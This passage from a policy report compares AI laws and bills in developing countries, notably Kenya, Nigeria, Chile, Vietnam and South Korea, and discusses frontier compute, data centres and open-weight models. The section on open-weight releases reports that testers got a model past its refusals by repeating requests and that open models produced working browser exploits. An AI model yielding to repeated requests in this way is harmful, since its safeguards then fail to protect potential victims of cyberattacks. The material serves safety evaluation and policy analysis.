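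### The burden on local firms

Kenyan critics mostly worry that the bill demands too much from small companies. The Standard's *Kenya's Artificial Intelligence Bill should encourage innovation, not suffocate it* warns that a student launching a small digital project could face rules designed for billion-dollar companies. It suggests that start-ups with a turnover below 100 million shillings make simpler disclosures instead of undergoing full compliance audits, and argues that regulation could otherwise favour established companies. Gichana (2026), in *Examining Kenya’s Artificial Intelligence Bill Amid Geopolitical Pressure and Regulatory Challenges*, calls the bill comparatively hard for a country at an early stage of AI development.

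The bill's text supports much of this criticism. The bill exempts people who use AI privately, but the student would become a provider by launching a product under their own name. A start-up that advises farmers could be high-risk just because it works in agriculture. The disclosure duty in clause 28 makes no exception for minimal-risk products such as spam filters, which TechCabal describes as largely unregulated. For a start-up at the proposed turnover limit, the maximum fine would be 5 per cent of its annual turnover.

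Nyamu argues that the bill is needed because existing law leaves gaps. She wants a dedicated office to oversee AI risks, promote public understanding and align Kenya with global standards (Nyarangi, 2026, *Karen Nyamu sponsors bill to regulate use of AI*). These are reasons Kenya might need a regulator, but they do not address the objection about cost.

The bill's main concession to small firms is the regulatory sandbox, a supervised setting where companies can try out new products. Clause 29 lets the Commissioner set the sandbox's conditions but does not itself suspend any duty, although TechCabal presents the sandbox as a way to avoid the full burden of compliance at the start. A participant who breaks the conditions faces the same maximum fine, 5 million shillings, as a company that skips a risk assessment.

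The Nigerian bill's sponsors argue that clear rules will help business grow. Senator Shuaib Afolabi Salisu called the bill essential for clarity in electronic transactions, according to AllAfrica's *Nigeria Set to Lead Africa in Digital Economy, E-Governance*. AllAfrica's *Tijani* reported that the communications minister, Bosun Tijani, said it would unlock the private sector's potential and help the digital economy reach 21 per cent of national output by 2027. These arguments are stronger for electronic signatures and contracts, where uncertainty can stop a deal, than for AI assessments. The supporters that AllAfrica lists are public bodies, including the postal service and the communications regulator, so their backing is little evidence of what the bill would cost start-ups.

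A duty limited to the most capable models would avoid most of this burden, because a Kenyan start-up that builds on someone else's model would have no duties under it. Schwab and colleagues raise the possibility that countries with smaller AI industries draft more demanding rules, but in these three bills the heaviest practical demands fall on local firms. If Kenya adopted the turnover exemption, it would lose little protection against catastrophic misuse, because small firms were unlikely to find the dangerous capability anyway, but it would lose some protection against unfair or faulty products.

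### Status in December 2026

None of the three bills appears to have become law by December 2026. The latest dated evidence is from July for Nigeria and Chile and from August for Kenya.

Kenya's Senate sent the bill to its committee on information and communication technology. The digest gave the committee until 2 May to report, but the public could submit comments until 5 May, according to Ngugi's *AI Bill Moves to Senate Committee as Public Input Window Opens* (2026). At the end of August, Mzalendo's parliamentary monitoring site listed the bill at second reading, with no recorded vote, on its page *The Artificial Intelligence Bill*. EY's *Kenya publishes Artificial Intelligence Bill, 2026* (2026) notes that regulations would settle the scope of high-risk systems, assessment methods and compliance procedures after enactment.

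Nigeria's government expected to move much faster. In November 2025, Tijani said that President Bola Tinubu was waiting to sign the bill that month. The Senate passed it at second reading, according to News Express' *Senate moves to legalise AI, e-governance*, although the National Assembly's official tracker lists the dates of the first and second readings as unavailable. Channel Africa's *Nigeria moves closer to adopting binding artificial intelligence law* then reported that legislators would consider the bill before the end of March 2026. Schwab and colleagues still listed it as in committee on 30 July.

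A separate Nigerian bill would create a national AI commission, which IAPP's *Nigeria moves toward comprehensive AI regulation* describes as a body to oversee AI development and use. Legislators could give the commission the staff to test models, but they would still need to require foreign developers to cooperate.

Chile's bill has the weakest prospects. Two Chilean experts told Schwab and colleagues that they did not expect it to advance in its present form and that the administration that took office in March 2026 had not supported it. One said that academics, companies and civil society groups had all used public hearings to oppose the government's substitute text, which closely followed the EU Act. A new government could still take up the subject with a shorter bill or leave it to sectoral agencies.

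## How common the omission is and what explains it

Brazil's bill is the only one of the seven texts that gives developers of general-purpose AI duties of their own. The seven countries answer the five questions as follows:

| Country | Names a class of models? | Who bears the main duties? | What applies before release? | Does a dangerous capability trigger anything? | Must companies report serious incidents? |
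|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vietnam (law) | Only as something for the state to support | Providers and deployers of systems | Notice for medium- and high-risk systems; conformity assessment for high-risk ones | Only on a broad reading of "high-risk" | Yes, including developers |
| Peru (law) | No | Developers and implementers of systems | Impact assessments and security audits, for public bodies only | No | No |
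| Kazakhstan (law) | No; it defines models as specialised | Owners and holders of systems | Nothing for most systems | Perhaps, through the ban on certain functional capabilities | No |
| Brazil (bill) | Yes: general-purpose systems and generative AI | Developers, with other duties for distributors and deployers | Self-assessment; for systemic risk, a record of tests and remaining risks | Probably, if it could seriously affect fundamental rights | Yes |
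| Kenya (bill) | Generative AI, but only for rules on deepfakes | Providers or deployers of systems | Risk and human rights assessments for high-risk systems | Only if regulations or guidelines add it | No |
| Nigeria (bill) | Generative AI, without separate duties | Providers | Nothing clear | No | No |
| Chile (bill) | General-purpose systems, without separate duties | Providers and deployers | Nothing clear | No | No |

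Outside Brazil, a regulator would have to interpret the existing text broadly or write new rules before the pathogen result had any legal effect. These seven cases cannot show whether developing countries are unusual in omitting rules for these models, because that would require a comparison with richer countries.

### Twenty jurisdictions without a frontier developer

Schwab and colleagues cover the EU and nineteen other jurisdictions. Four are in Europe (the United Kingdom, France, Germany and Switzerland), four in the Americas (Brazil, Chile, Peru and Canada) and three in Africa (Kenya, Nigeria and South Africa). The other eight are India, Japan, South Korea, Taiwan, Singapore, Israel, the United Arab Emirates and Australia. None of the twenty hosted a frontier developer when the research closed on 30 July 2026. Mistral in France and Cohere in Canada build general-purpose models, but published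 estimates put their training compute below SB 53's threshold of 10^26 operations.

The team searched statutes, decrees, official guidance, strategies and bills for provisions in four areas: assessing systemic risk; evaluating models or verifying claims about them; prohibiting uses or capabilities and watching for breaches; and reporting serious incidents. They found 101 relevant instruments containing 382 provisions.

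The researchers also recorded 205 absences. They counted an absence only after a researcher had checked every class of official source with the same search terms and an outside expert had pointed to nothing further. In an ordinary tracker of AI laws, a blank may only mean that nobody looked. The researchers accept that a search with more resources could still overturn some of these absences.

Only 85 of the 382 provisions, or 22 per cent, are in binding law. The rest are in guidance, strategies and bills. Of the twenty binding instruments, fifteen impose obligations without defining general-purpose AI or a sub-class such as generative AI. The exceptions are the EU AI Act, South Korea's AI law and its decree, an Australian online safety standard and Brazil's resolution on AI in the courts. A law against sexual deepfakes doesn't need such a definition because it punishes whoever makes or shares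 the image, but a duty to test advanced models does, because developers need to know which models it covers.

Schwab and colleagues found that jurisdictions other than Korea had adopted the EU's classification of high-risk systems, but that none had adopted its classification of general-purpose models by name. Most of the seven countries fit this pattern closely. Brazil's bill is the nearest to an exception because it has its own version of systemic risk for systems. Vietnam's October drafts would have been a clearer exception, but lawmakers never passed them.

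Only the EU and Korea have economy-wide rules in force that require developers to assess systemic risk. Other binding rules in the sample apply to groups that existing law already governed, such as Brazilian courts or Australian internet services.

The prohibitions have a similar gap. Of the 127 the team recorded, 90 concern a use of AI, 24 a capability and 13 a harmful outcome. One concerns chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, and none concerns offensive cyber capability. The study excluded defence and national security law, which may contain further bans. Ordinary criminal law may also already forbid making a biological weapon by any means, but it would not require the example model's developer to find out whether the model can help someone make one.

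The study's figures have limits. The researchers chose jurisdictions for regional spread and for the languages they could read, so the percentages do not represent the world as a whole. They built their framework partly from the EU Act, which makes the EU look more complete than a neutral framework might. They also counted texts and did not observe practice. A Japanese expert told them that companies understand ministry guidance to mean "obey", so Japanese companies may be less free than the lack of binding rules suggests. The sample excludes Vietnam and Kazakhstan, so the study offers no independent check on two of the three enacted laws.

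### Rich and developing countries compared

Seven members of the sample are clearly developing countries: Brazil, Chile, India, Kenya, Nigeria, Peru and South Africa. UNCTAD's definition also includes Singapore, Taiwan and the United Arab Emirates, but this report groups them with the developed economies because they are rich, which makes the comparison more useful. The following counts sort Schwab and colleagues' results this way. The counts exclude EU law for France and Germany, and the rules of a Dubai free zone for the Emirates.

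| What the jurisdiction has of its own | Seven developing countries | Thirteen richer jurisdictions |
|---|---|---|
| A definition of general-purpose AI or a sub-class, in any instrument | 5 | 12 |
| A binding provision in force that concerns general-purpose AI | 3 | 7 |
| Any provision on reporting serious incidents, including proposals | 3 | 7 |
| A binding, economy-wide duty on developers to assess the most advanced models | 0 | 2 |

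The richer group does slightly better on most rows, but eleven of its thirteen members have no model-level duty of their own either. The United Kingdom has twelve binding provisions, all in laws on online safety and crime, and none applies to the provider of a general-purpose model. None of Japan's twenty-five provisions is binding.

Both of the jurisdictions with such a duty are rich, but this could easily be chance. If two of the twenty had adopted one at random, the probability that both came from the richer thirteen would be:

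(13/20) × (12/19) ≈ 0.41

The figure is only a guide to how little a gap of two against none can prove, because the sample is not random and countries do not legislate at random.

India and South Africa reached the same result without borrowing the EU's risk levels. India has nine instruments on general-purpose AI, but the only binding one regulates online intermediaries such as social media platforms. In South Africa, Schwab and colleagues found no instruments in scope. The government withdrew its Draft National AI Policy in April 2026. A country with no AI law has no model duties, but it hasn't chosen, as Peru did, to regulate uses rather than models.

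*Global Index on Responsible AI 2026* (Adams, Adeleke and colleagues, 2026), a much larger survey, does find a gap between rich and poor countries, though on a different question. It assessed 135 countries on matters such as workers' rights, safety and governments' own use of AI. Where a country had an active framework on one of these matters, the framework was binding in 22 per cent of cases in the Global South and 58 per cent in the North. (The first figure matches Schwab and colleagues' 22 per cent only by coincidence.) The EU AI Act accounts for about two-thirds of the enforceable protections that countries gained since the index's first edition.

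The index covers national policy up to 30 September 2025, before Vietnam and Kazakhstan passed their laws, and excludes AI companies and individual systems. It therefore supports the general point that binding AI rules of any kind are scarcer in poorer countries. Duties on model developers are scarce nearly everywhere.

### South Korea's rule for the largest models

South Korea has no frontier developer by Schwab and colleagues' measure, but its AI Framework Act, which took effect on 22 January 2026, includes a duty for the largest models. Most of the Act's obligations apply to "high-impact AI", according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *SK AI Framework Act Comparison Table* (2025). In CSET's translation, *Framework Act on the Development of Artificial Intelligence and Establishment of Trust* (2025), the Act defines that term by a list of areas of use, including hiring, loans, medical devices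 and drinking water.

Schwab and colleagues contradict themselves on whether any jurisdiction outside the EU imposes a binding evaluation duty on model developers. They say in the abstract that none does, but in the body of the paper they count Article 30 of the Korean Act as such a duty.

Article 30 of South Korea's AI Basic Act is headed "Support for verification and certification" in the Korea Legislation Research Institute's English version (2025), and the heading has the same meaning in the institute's version of the later, amended Act. Chambers' *A Blueprint for AI Governance* explains that the article lets the science minister support organisations that seek certification voluntarily. The binding duty is in Article 32, on safety, which requires operators above a compute threshold to identify, assess and mitigate risks. Operators may also have to report to the ministry on what they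 have done, according to Cooley's *South Korea's AI Basic Act* (2026).

Korea therefore does require developers to assess risk, but under a different article from the one the paper cites. The abstract is still defensible if "evaluation" means testing what a model can do. The ministry's guidelines list adversarial testing as a good practice, according to Baker Botts' *South Korean Ministry of Science and ICT Issues Package of Regulations*. Schwab and colleagues worked from AI-assisted translations of the Korean texts, which may explain why the paper cites the wrong article.

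The duty covers very few models. The decree under the Act sets the threshold at 10^26 operations, the same figure as SB 53 and ten times the EU's. According to DLA Piper's *Artificial Intelligence in South Korea*, the duty applies only if a system above that threshold also uses cutting-edge technology and poses a risk that could significantly affect people's safety and fundamental rights.

The example model fails the first condition, because its 3.6 × 10^25 operations are 36 per cent of the threshold. Korea treats the compute threshold as a minimum, so the pathogen result cannot bring the model into the class. In the EU, compute creates a presumption, and the Commission can also designate a smaller model.

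If the developer had used three times as much compute, or 1.08 × 10^26 operations, the model would meet the first condition but could also escape the rules. Once competitors had overtaken it, the developer could argue that it no longer used cutting-edge technology, even though it could still guide a novice through making the pathogen.

*South Korea sets AI safety rules, first in world* (Jie, 2026) reported that when the Act took effect, the government believed no existing model, Korean or foreign, met the criteria. Developers have released more capable models since, so this may have changed. The government also promised at least a year without investigations or penalties. After that, it can fine a company up to 30 million won (about 20,300 US dollars), but only for ignoring an order to correct a breach. The maximum fine is roughly half that in Kenya's bill and about 4 per cent of the cost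 of the $500,000 safety test in the Kenyan example.

Korea's Act solves one problem that Kenya's bill leaves open. It applies to foreign systems that affect Korean users or markets, and it requires foreign AI companies operating there to appoint a local representative, so officials would at least have someone to ask about a model's risks.

South Korean officials called the rule a world first, although the EU's duties for models with systemic risk had applied since August 2025. For other countries, the rule is more interesting as evidence that a government can pass one without having a frontier developer. *Emulating Brussels but Recalibrating in Seoul* (Park, 2026) attributes the Act's European design to the science ministry, which wanted to legislate quickly and extend its authority into AI, and to the need to win over activists and progressive lawmakers. None of these ordinary domestic motives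 depends on being home to a company like OpenAI.

### Copying the EU's earlier draft

None of the seven governments appears to have published a reason for leaving out rules for frontier and general-purpose models, so any explanation has to be based on the drafting history and on how well it fits the cases.

The simplest explanation for the omission is that drafters worked from the European Commission's 2021 proposal for the AI Act, which had no chapter on models. This fits Brazil, whose 2023 bill set no separate duties for developers of general-purpose systems. Senators added them in 2024, after the EU had agreed its own. The explanation might also fit Kenya, whose bill mentions only systems in its definition of a provider, as the 2021 proposal did. But Kenya's Senate published the bill in February 2026, nineteen months after the EU published the adopted Act, and nothing on record shows which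 version the drafters used.

The use of an old template does not explain the enacted laws well. The drafters in Peru and Kazakhstan had probably seen the adopted EU AI Act. Vietnam's drafters certainly had, since they included its duties for models in their October drafts and then removed them, a decision that an old template cannot explain.

Drafters who looked beyond the EU for a model would have found little help in treaties. The Council of Europe's Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence, which opened for signature in September 2024, is the only binding international treaty on AI. According to Schwab and colleagues, it covers AI systems in general and mentions neither loss of control nor AI assistance with weapons of mass destruction.

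### No developer at home, and few evaluators

A government without a frontier developer cannot inspect the place where a model is trained or threaten to withdraw the company's licence, so it may see little point in writing duties it cannot enforce. Anton Leicht, a critic of current thinking on middle powers, argues that such countries should concentrate on how AI is deployed.

The lack of a frontier developer could explain why model duties are rare across the sample, but it cannot explain why some jurisdictions have them and others don't. None of the twenty jurisdictions has a frontier developer, yet the EU and Korea legislated model duties and Brazil's Senate approved them. A proper test would compare these jurisdictions with the United States and China, which Schwab and colleagues left out. California has several frontier developers and has passed a law for them, which is consistent with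 the explanation but is only one case.

A related explanation is that poorer countries lack the experts to evaluate models. In a foreword to Adams and colleagues' index, Robert Opp, the UN Development Programme's chief digital officer, includes a lack of technical evaluation capacity among the conditions that hold back implementation. Kenya's proposed Commissioner would face this constraint.

A lack of technical expertise does not explain the omission. Eleven of the twenty jurisdictions in Schwab and colleagues' sample have an AI safety institute or similar evaluation body, including the United Kingdom, Japan, Canada and Singapore. Most of these jurisdictions still impose no binding duty on developers, and only the EU's AI Office can act on what an evaluation finds. Expertise evidently doesn't lead to legislation by itself. A law could also require developers to pay for testing and send the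 results to a regulator that has only a small staff to read them.

### Reliance on existing regulators

The clearest documentary evidence for any of the explanations comes from India, where leaving models out is stated policy. Its November 2025 guidelines, which Park quotes, say the general approach is to govern applications through sectoral regulators and "not to regulate the underlying technology itself". They add that existing laws can cover AI applications and that, on the current assessment of risks, India does not need a separate AI law.

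Elsewhere, too, governing general-purpose AI has mostly fallen to existing institutions. Schwab and colleagues counted 144 bodies with a role in it, and 113 of them existed before they took on that role. A financial regulator already supervises banks, so it can issue guidance on chatbots without waiting for a new law, and banks will take the guidance seriously. It has no such authority over the company that trained the model. If a country makes its existing regulators responsible for AI, the rules will tend to reach the firms those regulators already supervise.

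Schwab and colleagues hypothesize that reliance on existing regulators helps explain the omission, but the evidence from the seven countries is mixed. Peru fits the hypothesis, since its AI authority passes suspected violations to other agencies. Kenya fits less well because its bill would create a new AI Commissioner but includes no model duties. Brazil's bill also fits poorly, since it relies heavily on existing authorities, including the central bank and the data protection agency, yet keeps duties for general-purpose AI. Existing regulators make a use-based law easier to write and run, but a country that relies on them can still regulate models.

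### Other priorities and industrial policy

Governments may also give other issues higher priority. *The Global Majority in International AI Governance* (2026), by Chinasa Okolo and Mubarak Raji, documents how international discussions neglect the priorities of the Global Majority, the countries outside the rich West that are home to most of the world's people. According to Schwab and colleagues, Okolo and Raji see national and regional strategies as the most practical way to correct this. For example, eleven states from outside the Council of Europe took part in the talks on its convention. Five were Latin American, but none was from Africa, South Asia or Southeast Asia.

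Much national AI policy concerns access to computing power, skills, local languages and industry, and Schwab and colleagues acknowledge that this part of AI policy is more pressing for many governments. Consistent with this, 106 of the 135 countries in Adams and colleagues' index have active policies on AI literacy, while only 28 have set up independent oversight bodies.

The seven countries' documents show these priorities. Vietnam's law provides state funding for general-purpose models, Peru's statute has the promotion of AI in its title, and Nigeria's minister presented his country's bill as a way to expand the digital economy. But the documents don't link these priorities to the omission. A government can want more AI and still ask a foreign developer for its safety tests, and Vietnam tried to do both in its October drafts.

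Industrial policy, in the narrow sense of protecting local AI companies, explains the omission better in richer countries than in poorer ones. A Canadian expert told Schwab and colleagues that Canada preferred sectoral rules because its government prioritised commercialising AI. Korean officials said their Act was designed mainly to help the domestic industry grow. Korea still included a duty for the largest models, but made the conditions so strict that, by its own account, no company had to comply at first. Industrial policy there seems to have affected how strong the duty was more than whether it existed.

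Protecting domestic industry is a poor explanation for the omission in Kenya's bill, because the bill's broad duties burden local firms more than a duty limited to the largest models would. Senators with that aim would have had good reason to put more of the burden on foreign developers.

### Pressure from companies and foreign governments

Countries that depend on foreign models may hesitate to regulate the companies that supply them. Vilas Dhar, president of the Patrick J. McGovern Foundation, which funds work on AI, argues this in his foreword to Adams and colleagues' index. He thinks AI frameworks in the Global South stay non-binding mainly because governments lack bargaining power, and he rejects the usual explanation that they lack skill. He draws on his experience and cites no case of a supplier making a government back down. Peru, his example of a country with an ambitious binding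 law, places few requirements on foreign model developers. This is consistent with his argument but could have other causes.

Lobbying over model rules is easiest to document in Korea. The technology trade association CCIA (2025) asked the government to treat a deployer as the developer, with the developer's obligations, if it substantially modifies a general-purpose system for a high-impact use. CCIA argued that whoever controls the final application can best manage its risks. This argument is fair for a hiring tool but weak for a dangerous capability that the model had before the deployer modified it.

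*One Law Sets South Korea's AI Policy* (2025), from the Washington think tank ITIF, went further and urged Korea to drop compute as a criterion. It recommended that the country's AI safety institute test systems after deployment and publish the results. Such tests would catch failures that a compute threshold misses, but they would come too late to stop a dangerous release. The government kept the threshold despite the lobbying.

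Brazil's record is similar. The bill kept its duties for systemic risk, although Google, Meta and the main industry confederation opposed it. The public record does not show who asked senators to delete the broader duty on generative AI.

Commercial pressure is the most plausible explanation in Vietnam, because the draft that cut the model duties also eased other burdens on foreign firms. However, no document shows that a company or a foreign government requested the change. The idea that outside pressure kept model duties out in Peru, Kazakhstan, Kenya and Nigeria is conjecture. In Chile, companies were among the bill's many opponents, and they objected to all of it.

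A worldwide turn towards lighter AI regulation, which Park dates to about 2025, may also have played a part. In January 2025, a Canadian AI bill that had influenced Korea's legislation lapsed. In February the US government attacked the EU's approach at the Paris summit, and in November the European Commission proposed to delay its own high-risk rules. This trend could have discouraged any strict AI law, but it explains the omission of model duties less well, because the EU kept those duties and moved to postpone its rules on high-risk uses instead. Vietnam dropped the model duties but kept rules on high-risk uses.

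## Where frontier models are trained, run and released

Whether the omission matters depends partly on who builds the most capable models, where they are trained and run, and how they reach users in countries such as Kenya and Peru.

### Who has trained the largest models

Few developers publish their training compute, so outsiders have to estimate it. In mid-2025, Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI development, knew of 33 models that had probably been trained with at least 10^25 operations, the level at which the EU presumes systemic risk. Twelve companies in four countries had built them.

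| Home country | Developers | Models | Largest estimate (operations) |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI, xAI | 26 | 4.6 × 10^26 (Grok-3) |
| China | ByteDance, Huawei, Zhipu (now Z.ai) | 4 | 3.6 × 10^25 (GLM-4-Plus) |
| France | Mistral | 2 | 2.1 × 10^25 (Mistral Large 2) |
| Saudi Arabia | Aramco | 1 | 1.1 × 10^25 (Metabrain) |

Alibaba passed the same level later in 2025, if Epoch AI's speculative figure of 1.5 × 10^25 for Qwen3-Max is right.

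Aramco, the Saudi state oil company, is the only developer on the list from a developing country other than China, and Saudi Arabia counts as a developing country only under UNCTAD's broad definition. Epoch calculated the training compute of Aramco's model from its parameter count and dataset size, and rates the figure as low-precision. The figure is only 10 per cent above the EU's threshold, so the model would fall below the threshold if the figure were slightly too high.

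No company from India or the United Arab Emirates appears. The best-known Emirati model of recent years is Falcon 180B, which a state research institute in Abu Dhabi released in 2023. It has 180 billion parameters and its developers trained it on 3.5 trillion tokens, so the usual rule of thumb gives:

6 × (1.8 × 10^11) × (3.5 × 10^12) ≈ 3.8 × 10^24 operations

That is about a tenth of the example model's compute. Schwab and colleagues count neither country as home to a frontier developer.

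All known developers of models trained with more than 10^26 operations are American. Epoch AI's first confirmed case is xAI's Grok-3, from February 2025, and the largest training run it knows of is for Grok-3's successor, Grok 4, at about 5 × 10^26. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 may also have exceeded the threshold, but the estimate is speculative and ranges from half the threshold to twice it. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) wrote in October that outside analysts also placed a recent OpenAI model above 10^26. Epoch's estimate for GPT-5 is lower, at 6.6 × 10^25, and also speculative.

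Nobody outside the AI companies has a reliable 2026 count of models trained with more than 10^26 FLOP. Epoch AI's table has no training compute figure for most 2026 models. *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (Epoch AI, 2025) projected about 30 notable models above that threshold by the start of 2027, with 10 in its conservative scenario and 80 in its aggressive one.

When a developer discloses too little, Epoch often infers a model's training compute from benchmark scores. When it tested this method on models whose compute it knew, the estimates were off by a factor of 2.2 on average. The method put Alibaba's Qwen-2.5 72B at 1.5 × 10^25 operations, but the true figure was 7.9 × 10^24. A regulator that relied on the estimate to apply a 10^25 threshold would have wrongly presumed that the model posed systemic risk. Epoch also lists 22 models that it believes are below 10^25,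 though it cannot rule out that they are above it. A country that wants a compute threshold therefore needs to require developers to report their models' training compute.

Compute has also become a worse guide to capability. Kimi K2.5, which the Chinese company Moonshot released in January 2026, took an estimated 5.8 × 10^24 operations to train, just over a quarter of what the original GPT-4 took. It scores 148 on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one number. GPT-4 scored 126, and GPT-5, which used about eleven times Kimi's compute, scores 150. A country that copied the EU's threshold but not the Commission's power to designate models below it could not place Kimi K2.5 in the stricter class.

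### Who controls the computing power

Five American companies (Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle) owned about 71 per cent of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025, up from 63 per cent in early 2024, according to Epoch AI. The share located in the United States could be lower, because some of these companies' chips are in data centres abroad, or higher, because the figure leaves out other American owners.

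OpenAI and Anthropic mostly rent their computing power from cloud companies. A developer and the data centre it uses can therefore be in different countries and have different owners, which gives a government two companies to regulate.

The leading developers also use only part of the world's AI computing power. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI used 10 to 15 per cent of it at the end of 2025, and that OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and the AI laboratories of Google and Meta together probably used less than half. In principle, a company in India or Brazil could rent enough for a large training run without owning a data centre, although money, skilled staff and the cloud company's consent would be harder to get. A country without large data centres might therefore still have a large developer one day.

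### Data centres in the Gulf and Malaysia

The Gulf is the most likely place outside the United States and China for computing on the necessary scale. In May 2025, the American and Emirati governments announced plans for a 5-gigawatt campus in Abu Dhabi, which the Emirati company G42 would build. OpenAI and Oracle are to operate the first gigawatt, known as Stargate UAE, and the partners expected its first 200 megawatts to come online in 2026. For comparison, the site Amazon built for Anthropic in New Carlisle, Indiana, has a capacity of about 1.1 gigawatts, according to Epoch AI. Saudi Arabia is pursuing similar plans through Humain, a company owned by its sovereign wealth fund.

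These projects depend on American permission. US rules of October 2023 required a licence to ship the most advanced AI chips to the Emirates, Saudi Arabia, Vietnam and Kazakhstan. In November 2025, the US Commerce Department allowed G42 and Humain to each buy the equivalent of up to 35,000 Nvidia GB300 chips, on condition that they met security and reporting requirements.

That would be enough to train a very large model. Such a chip can perform roughly 2.5 × 10^15 operations a second at the precision common in training. Suppose the developer achieves 40 per cent of that speed, a reasonable figure for a well-run cluster:

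35,000 × (2.5 × 10^15) × 0.4 = 3.5 × 10^19 operations a second

10^26 ÷ (3.5 × 10^19) ≈ 2.9 million seconds, or about 33 days

The example model would take about 12 days if all the chips worked on one task in one place, which a company with paying customers might not allow.

The companies' statements suggest that much of this capacity will run finished models. OpenAI promoted Stargate UAE as able to serve people within 2,000 miles. Microsoft, which has its own licences, said in November 2025 that its chips in the Emirates gave customers access to models from OpenAI, Anthropic and others. But the same hardware can also train models, and an operator could switch between the two uses without new construction.

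Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Oracle have each announced investments worth billions of dollars in Malaysia, and ByteDance, the Chinese owner of TikTok, has expanded there too. The October 2023 rules did not generally require a licence to ship chips to Malaysia, unless the buyer had its headquarters in China or another restricted country. They also did not generally stop a Chinese company from renting chips that someone else owned.

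A broader American rule, issued in January 2025, would have extended the licence requirement to most of the world and controlled exports of the parameters of closed models trained with more than 10^26 operations. The Trump administration abandoned it that May. In July 2025, Malaysia began requiring its own permit to re-export high-performance American AI chips. The permit is meant to prevent smuggling and does not regulate the use of chips that stay in the country.

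Suppose the developer of the example model trained its next model in Abu Dhabi. The export licence would govern who could use the chips and how they must be secured. The developer's contract with the data centre would cover price, reliability and access. But Schwab and colleagues found no binding, economy-wide duty on developers there to assess their most advanced models. EU law would apply once the developer offered the model in Europe. Until then, any rules on testing for dangerous capabilities would have to come from the developer's home jurisdiction.

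Malaysia is outside Schwab and colleagues' sample. In 2025 it had only voluntary national guidelines on AI ethics, and its government was preparing a bill. A developer training a model there that year would have had to comply with ordinary laws, such as those on electricity, personal data and trade in chips, but not with any Malaysian rule on what the model could do.

Both governments could change this more easily than Peru could. A large data centre needs land, power, water and permits, and the state can attach conditions to all of them. Abu Dhabi could require any developer that trains a model above a certain size to share its safety tests. But it would risk losing the project to a neighbour, since countries in the region have so far competed to attract data centres.

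### Has training moved to escape regulation?

One objection to model-level duties is that developers would train elsewhere. This is a hypothesis, and the evidence that training has moved concerns export controls rather than duties on models. The Wall Street Journal reported in June 2025 that Chinese engineers had flown to Malaysia with hard drives full of training data and rented servers with Nvidia chips. In November 2025, the Financial Times reported that Alibaba and ByteDance were training models in South-East Asian data centres, also to use chips that American export controls kept out of China.

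These cases show that a company can move a training run across a border quickly when it has a strong reason, but not that a safety duty would be such a reason. A rule that denies a company its hardware can stop the run altogether, while a duty to test a model costs little compared with training it. There appears to be no documented case of a developer moving a run to avoid a model-level safety duty.

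Under existing laws, developers would also gain little by relocating training. The duties in the EU Act, like those in Vietnam's October drafts, apply wherever a model was trained. To avoid them, a developer would have to stop selling in the market they cover, which is the more realistic danger for a small country. The relocation argument would be stronger against a law that regulated training itself, such as one requiring a licence for large training runs.

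### How far open-weight models lag behind

For open-weight models, the location of the developer and the data centre soon stops mattering. Epoch AI estimates that the best open-weight models have trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months on the Epoch Capabilities Index since January 2026. In October 2025, its estimate was three months. Researchers measure this lag as the number of months between an open-weight model's release and that of the earliest closed model with the same score.

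The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) looked only at cyber capabilities. Its *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, from July 2026, puts leading open-weight models four to seven months behind the frontier. The four-month figure comes from 70 short tasks, on which Z.ai's GLM-5.2, released in June 2026, did about as well as Claude Opus 4.6, released in February. The seven-month figure comes from simulated attacks on whole networks. In one of these, a 32-step attack that AISI thinks would take a human expert about 20 hours, GLM-5.2 got about as far as Claude Opus 4.5, released in November 2025.

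AISI had measured a lag of six to ten months for most of 2025 and concluded that the gap had narrowed. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* lists a newer estimate of six to seven months for the next version, GLM-5.3, as of October 2026. The two organisations used different tests, so the figures do not show that the gap has widened again, but they are a reason to doubt that it is steadily closing.

A short lag can still mean a large difference in ability. Two closed models from April 2026, Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, showed some of the biggest jumps in cyber capability that AISI had seen. AISI does not claim that open-weight models will repeat those jumps on the same schedule. CAISI, the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, judged GLM-5.2 significantly less capable than the strongest closed American models. The Decoder reported that in a joint British and American test,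 Moonshot's newer Kimi K3 beat GLM-5.2 but trailed the leading American models by a wide margin.

None of these tests covered biology, and AISI warns against applying its result to other capabilities. If the example model were closed, this evidence would not show how soon an open-weight model would give novices the same help with a pathogen.

Models behind the frontier can already be used for damaging cyberattacks. Epoch's researchers used GLM-5.3 to turn published security fixes for the Firefox browser into working attacks before users had received the update. Each attack cost roughly $1,000. In AISI's price comparison, one long attempt at a network attack cost about $85 with either of the Claude Opus models, an estimated $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek's V4-Pro.

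### Why the developer's duty ends with the download

A developer that keeps its model on its own servers can watch for misuse, filter requests, ban customers, repair weak safeguards and withdraw the model. AISI points out that a developer permanently gives up all of these options when it publishes the model's parameters. The developer can train the model to refuse dangerous requests before releasing it, but others can often remove that training. When V4-Pro refused some tasks, AISI's testers got it to comply by repeating the request a few times, without having to remove the training.

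Suppose the developer of the example model publishes its parameters and 10,000 people download them within five days. Vietnam's science ministry then learns of the pathogen problem and orders a recall under Article 12. The developer can take down its download page and publish a warning, but it cannot delete the copies or find out who is using them. A duty to report incidents would also help little, because the developer cannot see what users ask the downloaded copies.

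Only duties that the developer must meet before releasing a model still work: testing the model, removing dangerous material from its training data, and deciding whether to publish it. A law that applies only once a model is in local use comes too late to impose any of these duties.

Local law can still apply to local companies that host a copy of the model. If a cloud company in Nairobi sold access to it, Kenya's proposed Commissioner could order the company to filter requests or stop selling access. The Commissioner could do much less about someone running the model at home, which is becoming easier. Epoch found in August 2025 that models small enough for a consumer graphics card matched the performance of frontier models within a year.

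Few governments seem prepared for open-source models. *Frontier AI Safety and Governance* (2026), by the China-based World Internet Conference, assessed 24 countries on 22 indicators. One indicator covers open-source models, data governance and supply-chain security together, and fewer than 30 per cent of the countries had relatively stable arrangements on it. A country could therefore do badly on this indicator because of data governance or supply-chain security rather than open-source models.

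### How many people use these models in developing countries

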